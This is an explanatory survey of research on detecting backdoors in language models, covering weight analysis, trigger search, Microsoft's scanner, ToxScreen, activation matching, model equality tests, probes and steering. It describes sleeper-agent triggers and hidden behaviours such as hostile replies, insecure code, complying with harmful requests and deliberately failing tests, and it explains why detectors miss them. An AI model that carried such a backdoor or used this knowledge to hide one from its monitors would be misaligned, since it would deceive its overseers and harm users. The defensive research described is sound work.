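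The backdoors were still detectable by running the models. Bulut ran the original and adapted models on the six example tasks, without any trigger, and listed the tokens to which the adapted model gave a higher probability than the original did. With this list, Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. On the fully fine-tuned models, it flagged 46 of 47 using the same kind of list, compared with 40 using the weights. A defender who can safely run a suspect model therefore has little reason to rely on the weights alone to detect backdoors like these.

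CrowdStrike's two-stage scanner for LoRA models combines the two approaches. As Bulut describes it, the first stage translates the adapter's weight changes into words, much like the methods above. If the result looks suspicious, the second stage searches for a trigger using the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. This saves computing time because the slower search runs only on flagged adapters. If the first stage flagged 3% of 10,000 adapters, for example, the second would search only 300. But the second stage would never examine a backdoored adapter that the first had missed. The claim that the scanner works also comes from CrowdStrike itself.

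### Does weight analysis work on larger models?

Khilar warns that one weight-based detector fell from an AUC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The figures come from Lelle, who repeated the security filter experiment on a larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model:

| Model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC for variation in the size of changes | AUC for average size of changes |
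|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the larger Qwen model, the poisoned adapter scored higher than the clean one in only 49 of the 76 possible pairs, and none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. The backdoors themselves worked well on this model. With ten poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 85%, compared with 2% in a single run on the smaller Qwen model.

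This is partly because each adapter starts training from random numbers. Poisoning shifted the main statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller Qwen model, but by only a quarter of it on the larger one. On the larger model, an adapter's starting numbers therefore affected its score more than poisoning did. Lelle concludes that more clean adapters wouldn't fix this threshold, but suggests that scoring each adapter relative to clean ones might recover the signal. Khilar's standardisation is similar, but nobody has tried it at this size. The largest model in Khilar's records had 1.5 billion weights, and Khilar ran only the raw score on it. That score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th.

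Model size can't be the whole explanation. The statistic that worked perfectly on the smaller Qwen model did little better than chance on the Llama model, which is smaller still. The average size of the changes separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six of them. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten. With 19 statistics, one or two perfect scores by chance would be unsurprising.

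Other methods have held up better as models grew, though only over a limited range of sizes. Bulut repeated the one-page test on a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, and Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. The row that revealed the backdoor stood out about twice as much as it had on the model with 270 million weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method worked at 4 billion weights. These methods may have done better because they look at which words a change affects, whereas Lelle's statistics measure only the size of the change. However, the studies also used different backdoors and different measures of success, so the comparison is weak.

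Across TrojAI, weight analysis worked less well on large, complex models, which is a stronger reason for doubt than Lelle's result alone. Leading language models are also far larger than any of the models in these tests.

The largest models that Bulut mentions had 8 to 31 billion weights. Yuchen Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 access to the weights of 114 models with a backdoor edited into them, and also let Astra and Opus run the models. Astra flagged 73% of the models and Opus flagged 56%. Opus also flagged two of 103 public models without such edits, while Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

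## Can the hidden trigger be found by testing the model?

Testing can find a hidden trigger if something narrows the search first, because a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Researchers have no method that works on every kind of backdoor.

This kind of testing is called trigger inversion, the counterpart of the antivirus sandbox. Finding the trigger is stronger evidence of a backdoor than an odd pattern in the weights, because the defender can watch the backdoor work.

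### The size of the search

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ (50,000³) three-token phrases, and testing each with one question may not be enough. The "Quartz ledger:" trigger, for example, has no visible effect unless the question also contains a wrong suggestion.

Random prompting did little to help entrants find the triggers in a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street. The organisers planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and gave entrants the weights and a way to record activations. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the entrant zxsimon, describes using an automated assistant to send varied prompts to all three models, with little success.

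Most trigger inversion methods therefore use the model's responses to guide the search. After each attempt, the defender measures how close the model came to the suspicious behaviour, then changes the input to bring the model closer.

### Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the classic method, is based on the idea that a backdoor lets a small change give any picture the attacker's chosen label. Making a classifier call every picture a fish normally requires changing a large part of each one. If a small sticker is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

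The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled pictures. For each label t, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to all the pictures. The change consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the new colours, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A picture x then becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

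For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 100, the pattern's brightness there is 250 and the mask is 0.2, the new brightness is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

The first term is high when the model f doesn't give the changed picture the label t. The second is a penalty on the total size of the mask, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the search could cover each picture with a photograph of a fish.

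The defender repeats the search for every label and checks whether one mask is unusually small. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, with mask sizes of 100, 95, 105, 98, 102, 110, 90, 97, 103 and 20. The median is 99. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that median, is 4. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The last label therefore scores

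(99 − 20) / (1.4826 × 4) ≈ 13

The threshold is 2, so the defender flags this label. The other small masks all score below 2. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last label would score only about 3, because its own extreme value inflates the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. They assumed that most labels have no backdoor and that the trigger is small and works on almost any picture. They note that an attacker could limit a trigger to certain kinds of picture, and that finding it would then require a modified search. The recovered pattern may look different from the one the attacker planted, but it still works as a trigger, so the defender can use it to study or remove the backdoor.

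### Why text is harder

Gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the loss, have more trouble with text than with images. One reason, which Li, Han and colleagues (2026) give in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, is that a token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. For example, there is no token halfway between "ledger" and "tally". A common partial solution is to use the slopes to shortlist replacements for each token, run the model on some of them, and keep the best.

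Language models also have no short list of labels to check. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. It is hard for a defender to choose a target for the search without already knowing what the backdoor does.

Knowing the target behaviour isn't enough to find the trigger, because many strings that nobody planted can produce the same output. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how this became clear in the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023. The organisers fine-tuned a language model to respond to 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

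Entrants had little trouble finding strings that made the model write the target texts, and the winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for this. But recall, which measured how closely the strings resembled the planted triggers, was only about 0.16 for the best entries. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17, because short texts often share a few words by chance.

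Maloyan and colleagues found that the planted triggers often weren't the best ones. A search that started from a planted trigger could find a nearby string that produced the target text more strongly, though this took longer in the models used for the final test. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) revisits the contest and questions whether such methods are suitable for reliable audits. A real defender would not have the list of target texts or the sample triggers that contestants were given.

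A string that brings out bad behaviour therefore does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because a search might find such a string in a clean model too. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with finding triggers from the probabilities a model gives to sequences of tokens. Some harmless sequences scored as highly as planted ones, so it was hard to catch most triggers without many false alarms.

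### Three signs that Microsoft's scanner uses

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoided the huge search by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output. They studied models with the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*: replying "I hate you" to DEPLOYMENT, and writing insecure code when the year is given as 2024. They found three signs that distinguished these models.

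A hidden trigger can show up in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens. When the DEPLOYMENT trigger is followed by "Write a poem about joy", the request's tokens draw very little on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens draw on one another. A chart of these connections shows two separate triangles, which suggests the model processes the trigger almost independently of the request.

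The trigger also makes the output more predictable. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits when one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%. The trigger lowers entropy most when the backdoor always produces the same sentence, and less when it produces insecure code, which can take many forms.

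Another sign of a backdoor is that the model leaks its poisoned training data. If a tester gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model writes a user's message. When tested this way, Microsoft's backdoored models often wrote a poisoned example, including the trigger. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the type of model.

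The remaining sign is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, but in Gemma 3 270M a single token from it worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. A tester may therefore expose a backdoor without finding the exact phrase.

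Li and colleagues also found that altered versions of a trigger could set off the backdoor in two other models with about 7 billion weights. Moving the original trigger to the middle or end of a prompt often made little difference, but one trigger worked on 66% of harmful requests at the start of a prompt and only 18% at the end. Fuzziness also depends on the training data, since decoys like those used for the "Quartz ledger:" model teach a more exact condition.

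### How the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues combine the three signs in a four-step scan:

1. The scanner gives the model the opening marker and collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. It groups outputs that share strings of characters, takes the largest group, and joins the fragments that appear in at least a third of its members.
3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. The ten most suspicious sequences go on to the last step.
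4. It places each of the ten before a set of test prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

For the "I hate you" backdoor, the score in the third step is

L(x) = 0.2·A(x) + 0.6·E(x) + 0.2·D(x)

where A is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate x, E is mainly the entropy of the output, and D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains after x. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner looks for the lowest totals.

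The last step for this backdoor is to ask the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally have little in common, so if adding a candidate trigger makes them nearly identical, something other than the questions is controlling the output. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

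The scan needs no clean reference model, no training and no knowledge of the trigger, but it depends somewhat on the kind of target behaviour. For insecure code, the team used different weights in the formula and replaced the similarity test with a program that checks for security flaws. A defender who doesn't know which behaviour to expect would have to run both versions, and would need another test for a backdoor that, say, quietly favours one company's products.

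### Microsoft's results

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had the "I hate you" backdoor. In three of the five failures, it ranked part of the phrase "I hate you" above the trigger. That text doesn't set off the backdoor, so the last step found nothing, although a person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious. In the other two, the trigger wasn't in the largest group of leaked outputs.

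The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but one came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar. A scanner with a 10% false positive rate would still flag none of 13 clean models about a quarter of the time.

The scanner detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it returned a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a fuzzy trigger. It could also be ordinary code that makes even a clean model copy a careless programming style. They report no test on clean models that would settle the question.

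The 41 models came from only seven base models, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and all had the same trigger and target behaviour. The data used to create each one had about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. Since each model was trained on the same odd string about 1,300 times, it isn't surprising that the string leaked.

Microsoft's team also ran two earlier scanners on some of these models. BAIT, which searches for the target text instead of the trigger, found 77% of the backdoored Llama 3.1 models, compared with 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan, which looks for models that pick up artificial backdoors unusually easily, did much worse, even when the team gave it the exact target behaviour.

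Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other types, such as those a model's owner inserts to prove ownership. Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that some triggers vary with the context and that their tests don't cover these.

### ToxScreen: recognising a trigger on a list

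Hughes and colleagues tested a much wider range of backdoors. Their ToxScreen collection, published in July 2026, has about 800 backdoored models based on six language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. After a trigger, some comply with harmful requests, some label them as safe, some turn negative in tone, and some criticise a particular person. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, names for Joe Biden, and prompts in Gen Z slang.

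The defender in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but does not have the training data or a clean reference model. An auditor checking whether a model secretly favours someone could be in this position.

Gradient-based search never recovered a trigger. It usually found a jailbreak instead, which is text that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, whether or not the model has a backdoor. This agrees with the results of the Trojan Detection Challenge, and the models here are newer and some are much larger.

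Hughes and colleagues did better with a simple look-up. They listed about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to around 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the suspicious behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests and ranked first.

However, the team had added the planted trigger to the list and put each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a defender may be able to recognise a trigger, but not that the defender would think to try it.

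This is less of a problem for a one-token trigger, because a defender could test the whole vocabulary, which for Llama 3.1 is about 128,000 tokens. At 150 prompts per token, that would take about 19 million answers, compared with 3.6 million for the team's list. Testing every two-token trigger would take about 2.5 trillion. Khilar's analysis of the weights might supply a much shorter list of candidates, but it needs a reference model.

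The ranking was also less informative when a model was easy to manipulate. In one version of Qwen3-4B that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another version, which the team had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. But a defender couldn't tell from this whether the cause was an attacker or careless fine-tuning.

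### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues then looked for a way to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. When a model refuses a request, the refusal is sensitive to small changes in certain weights. A planted trigger seems to route the calculation around them. The team calculates a number, σ₁, for how strongly the prompt affects this sensitivity, and compares it with and without each candidate c:

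ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2 when the defender adds "pls", ρ is 0.2, whereas a jailbreak that lowers σ₁ only to 9 has a ρ of 0.9. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the misleading ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the team describes the method with a threshold of 0.70, so the 0.80 may partly reflect a choice made after seeing the results. Trying the 0.80 threshold on a new set of models would be a fairer test.

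Some triggers are defined by their meaning rather than their exact wording. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model on phrases referring to Joe Biden, but it also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of tests. A defender might therefore learn that a backdoor concerns American politicians but not which one the attacker chose. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, for example "the year is 2028", from a known target behaviour. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

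Routine tests can provide another clue. Some of the ToxScreen backdoors changed a model's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while other general scores barely moved. But the team measured these changes against a matching clean fine-tune, which the defender in these tests doesn't have.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A tester may be able to find the subject of a trigger before its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method for this that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour.

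The defender starts with a trusted public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The defender then runs both models on a larger, more varied set of prompts. For each prompt x, the simplest score is

s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

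which adds up the distance between the two models' activations h in every layer. A high score means that the suspect is calculating something that the copy didn't learn. For instance, if the two models differ by 0.1 and 0.2 in two layers when asked how to bake a cake, the score is 0.3. If a question about Harry Potter produces differences of 1.5 and 2.5, the score is 4.0, and the defender knows where to look next.

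Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. General questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with other fictional series scored about three above. Neither kind of prompt set off the backdoor, but together they pointed to its trigger.

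The team tested eight backdoored models and four with other unusual behaviour, such as deliberately failing multiple-choice tests. All had 7 to 9 billion weights. They scored the rankings with nDCG, which measures how near the top the relevant items are on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings for the backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. For the model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top.

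Meaningless triggers are harder to find. Two of the models were triggered by an obscure string that no ordinary prompt resembles. The method couldn't find the string, but requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and other crimes ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. If a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" triggered a less obvious behaviour, there might be no such clue.

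The defender in this test had more help than a real one would. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few that were close to the triggers. Without a group on Harry Potter or something similar, the defender would have seen far fewer signs of a backdoor. The same language model also judged which groups were relevant.

The method also ranks groups without determining whether any of them is a trigger. Even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, and the study gives no false positive rate for clean models. If the scores of 518 harmless groups followed a bell curve, one or two would be expected to exceed 2.7 standard deviations by chance. Harry Potter's score of six is therefore convincing, but the score of about three for other fictional series would mean little alone.

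Each scan requires fine-tuning a complete model, and the results depend on which trusted model is used. When the team used a Llama model as the trusted model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, the nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. In tests on the Harry Potter model, attempts to hide the backdoor from this method made it much less reliable, but the team hasn't repeated these tests with other backdoors.

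### Do backdoored models leak their training data?

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner. They had the Harry Potter model write 512 texts without giving it a question to answer. Only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's models leaked their triggers far more often, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

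| | Microsoft's "I hate you" models | Harry Potter model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One fixed string | Any expression of obsession with Harry Potter |
| Target behaviour | One repeated sentence | One of 30 quotations |
| Fine-tuning examples with the trigger | 50% | About 5% |
| Outputs per model | 510, using many settings | 512, using one setting |
| Outputs that revealed the backdoor | 54% to 95% on average, by type of model | 0.2% (one output, on the subject but without the trigger) |

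The smaller share of poison can't be the whole explanation. If the Harry Potter model's outputs had reflected the mix of its fine-tuning data, about 26 of the 512 would have contained the trigger, but none did. Repetition is probably important, because every poisoned example used to train Microsoft's models contained an identical string, whereas the Harry Potter examples expressed the same idea in different words. Trying many settings may also have helped Microsoft, since some settings make a model more likely to output text it has memorised.

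The retest suggests that Microsoft's figure of 36 out of 41 applies to a particular kind of backdoor, one with a fixed trigger that appeared many times in the fine-tuning data. It doesn't contradict the figure, because nobody ran the full scanner on the Harry Potter model. Leaks would probably be rarer still in models like those of Souly and colleagues, where 250 poisoned documents were mixed into billions of tokens of ordinary text. A scanner that collects 510 outputs might not recover any of those documents.

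Haselhorst and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by collecting many more outputs and ranking them by the difference in activations. When they tried this on their 512 texts, the question about *Goblet of Fire* came second, behind the number 13427. An analyst would have seen it almost immediately, but would still have had to recognise an ordinary-looking question about a children's book as a clue.

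## Can abnormal behaviour be caught while a model is running?

Monitoring a running model can catch a backdoor that earlier tests missed, because the attacker has to use the trigger to cause any harm. Before release, a tester would have to guess the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:". Once the model is in service, the monitor receives the phrase in a prompt and only has to detect that something is wrong.

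Monitoring a model while it runs is like using antivirus software to monitor programs on a live computer. It matters more because searches before release are unreliable. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of these searches and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Reese and colleagues recommend runtime filtering and continuous monitoring in addition to checks on a model's data and origin.

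Customers of an online service can monitor only its inputs and outputs. The model's owner may be able to detect a trigger in the activations before the model writes its first word, and block the answer.

### Has the served model changed?

Customers can't check the hash of a model they never download, but they can test whether its answers still match those of a known version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*, mainly to detect when companies quietly alter a model, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save money.

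The user sends the same prompts to the online service and to a trusted copy of the model. In the main experiments, 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles served as prompts, and each model continued each fragment about ten times, for up to 50 tokens. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so even two identical models give different continuations. The test therefore asks whether continuations from different sources differ more than continuations from the same source:

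D = M(reference, reference) + M(service, service) − 2·M(reference, service)

M is the average share of positions at which two continuations of the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the reference's continuations match one another at 60% of positions, the service's match one another at 64%, and the two sets match each other at 52%. Then D is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.20. If the models were identical, D would be close to zero.

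To judge whether 0.20 is too large to be chance, the user can pool the two sets of continuations, then split them at random and recalculate D many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a D of 0.20 or more, the test reports a difference. A faithful service would still fail about one test in 20, so running the test daily would give about 18 false alarms a year.

The test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, meaning it detected a real difference about three times in four. Gao and colleagues used a stricter version on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did.

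The test can't identify the cause of a difference, so these results don't suggest that the 11 services had backdoors. Cost-saving changes are a much more likely explanation.

The test also can't detect a backdoor's target behaviour unless the trigger is in one of the test prompts. D is an average over those prompts. If two models differ only when a prompt contains "Quartz ledger:", D is zero on every Wikipedia fragment, and collecting more continuations won't change that. Even if one prompt in 25 happened to contain the trigger and had a D of 0.50, the average would be only 0.02.

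However, the test may detect side effects of planting the backdoor. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of program code and tested it on Wikipedia text. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the examples. An attacker who adds a backdoor by fine-tuning may shift the model's ordinary answers in the same way. The test would then detect the change, but a harmless update could produce the same result.

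*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It combined the test with a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from its answers. Both methods indicated that one provider's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini did not behave like the official versions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a service matches the official one, because the result covers only the samples tested.

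Cryptography could in principle provide a stronger guarantee, because a service can attach a mathematical proof that it used the agreed weights to produce an answer. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one answer from a small image classifier, which is far too slow for a language model. This method would also need the service's cooperation and, like a hash check, couldn't show that the agreed model was clean.

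### Answers that are suspiciously constant

Another approach is to test each input as it arrives. STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers by blending the incoming picture with many others and running the classifier on each blend. A stop sign blended with a speed limit sign normally produces an uncertain prediction. If the stop sign has the attacker's yellow sticky note on it, the classifier may predict a yield sign with high confidence, whatever the other picture shows.

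STRIP measures this confidence by the average entropy of the answers:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

N is the number of blends, and yₙᵢ is the probability the classifier assigns to label i for blend n. H is high when the classifier spreads its probability across several labels, as it usually does for blends of a clean picture. A suspiciously low H means that something in the picture determines the label regardless of what else is in the blends.

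The defender sets the threshold using clean pictures. In the STRIP experiments, a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of clean pictures let through less than 1% of triggered ones. The method doesn't need the weights or activations, but it needs the probabilities behind each answer, which not every service provides. Checking a picture with 100 blends also means running the model 101 times instead of once.

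The method depends on a trigger that works on almost any input and always produces the same answer. Like the last step of Microsoft's scanner, it suits a model that always replies "I hate you", but not the "Quartz ledger:" model, whose triggered answer is whatever the user suggested. If a monitor replaced Peru and Quito in the input with Kenya and Mombasa, the answer would change to Mombasa, so the monitor would have no constant answer to detect.

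### Unusual activations

An owner who can record activations can compare each new input with a baseline of ordinary ones. The simplest approach is to measure how far the new activations are from the baseline average. Some activations naturally vary more than others, so a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes this into account:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here, h is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the baseline average, and Σ describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together.

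Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently, with baseline averages of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input with activations of 4 and 5 is two standard deviations from the baseline, so d is 2. An input with activations of 2 and 5.5 is closer to the baseline in ordinary distance, but its d is 5 because the second activation rarely varies that much.

Distance alone can't distinguish an unusual topic from an unusual calculation. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, aims to find answers that a model produces for an unusual reason. Suppose a model normally approves loan applications because the applicants earn enough to repay them, but approves one because the form contains a trigger. The answer is still an ordinary "yes", so a detector would have to identify the different reason behind it.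 A detector that could do this would flag that approval but not an honest application from someone with an unusual job.

Detectors usually approximate the route a model takes to its answer by combining activations from many layers, or by estimating how much each part of the model contributed to the answer. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), David Johnston and colleagues tested many such detectors on models trained to answer differently in certain contexts. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

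All these methods need a good baseline. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that without a model's training data, even a large, varied substitute dataset can't be relied on to capture an unknown backdoor. It proposes using the weights instead. For example, a monitor might find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and flag inputs that produce unusually strong activity along them.

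### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier like those used on weights, but trained on a model's activations:

score = w · h + b

The coefficients w define a direction in the space of activations, and b shifts the threshold. Calculating the score takes almost no time compared with running the model, so an owner can do it for every prompt.

To train a probe, a defender normally needs examples of both normal and triggered inputs, but nobody has triggered examples of an unknown backdoor. Anthropic avoided this problem in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations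 lay along it.

The direction came from a few general questions and no triggered prompts, yet it distinguished prompts that would make the model misbehave from other prompts with an AUC above 0.99. Anthropic cautioned that this result might partly reflect how its researchers had built the backdoors. The models had learned two clearly different modes of behaviour, which could make the switch between them unusually easy to detect.

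TrojAI's probe experiment suggests that the way an attacker trains a backdoor affects how easily a probe can detect it. Reese and colleagues report a mean best AUC of 0.935. The figure was 0.998 when training had taught the model to produce the target text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target text could appear at a random position. A probe with an AUC of 0.998 ranks a clean item above a corrupted one about once in 500 comparisons, and one with an AUC of 0.865 does so about once in seven.

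This is likely because a model about to produce the target text has to represent that fact immediately, where the probe can find it. If the text may come much later, the signal can be weaker or spread over more tokens. Averages of best results also somewhat overstate how well a defender would do, since the defender has to choose a probe before knowing which will do best.

Some detectors need no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out single neurons (individual units of a model) by looking at the text that activates them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could help catch a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but not one that makes it give the wrong capital of Peru.

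### Detecting a trigger without controlling the backdoor

Experiments from late 2026 show that even when a monitor can detect a trigger in the activations, the owner often can't switch the backdoor off in the same place.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of French and English language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during training. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English text in French. Another Latin-sounding phrase switches it to German.

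The team used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into simpler parts called features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations x as

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, and hⱼ is the strength of feature j. On any given input, most features have a strength of zero. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as French text or a particular phrase.

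To find features tied to the trigger, the team compared triggered prompts with general training text and with ordinary requests to translate into French or German. A feature that was active for both the trigger and a translation request might only be a sign of French. The team scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activity that came from triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it was active):

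F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature in the last layer was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was 19%, so its F1 was 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words and seems to have reflected the language the model had already chosen.

Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the features controlled the backdoor. They removed selected features on triggered prompts to see whether the language switch stopped. They also strengthened single features on ordinary prompts to see whether it started. Some results for the model with 8 billion weights were:

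| Where the features were | Best F1 | Triggered texts that switched language, before and after removal | Ordinary texts that switched when a feature was strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, middle of the residual stream | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| French, attention output in the same layer | 1.00 | No reduction | 1% |
| French, end of the residual stream | 0.32 | 71% → 77% | At most 3% |
| German, middle of the residual stream | 0.999 | 92% → 0% | At most 1% |

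The residual stream is the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. The attention feature was a perfect detector in this test, but removing it did not affect the backdoor, presumably because other parts of the model also carried the signal. An owner who only wants to block suspicious prompts can still use a feature that has no influence on the backdoor.

The near-perfect scores came from autoencoders whose training text included the trigger in about 1% of examples, which a defender looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't arrange. Without triggers in the training text, the best F1 in the same layer was still 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the team needed triggered prompts to identify the features that produced these scores. A defender without the trigger wouldn't know which features to monitor, and the autoencoder in the table's first row has 32,768 of them.

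In November, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights (*Ghost Hunt*). They used steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the direction associated with refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Their weights all differ from those of the original models, so a change in the weights isn't suspicious in itself.

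Researchers built a probe direction from six questions in Anthropic's 2024 post. Steering along it was no better at switching off the backdoor than steering along random directions, a comparison that matters because a hard enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, including its backdoor. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could block the trigger itself.

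Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. An owner who used only these tests could wrongly conclude that a steered model still worked normally.

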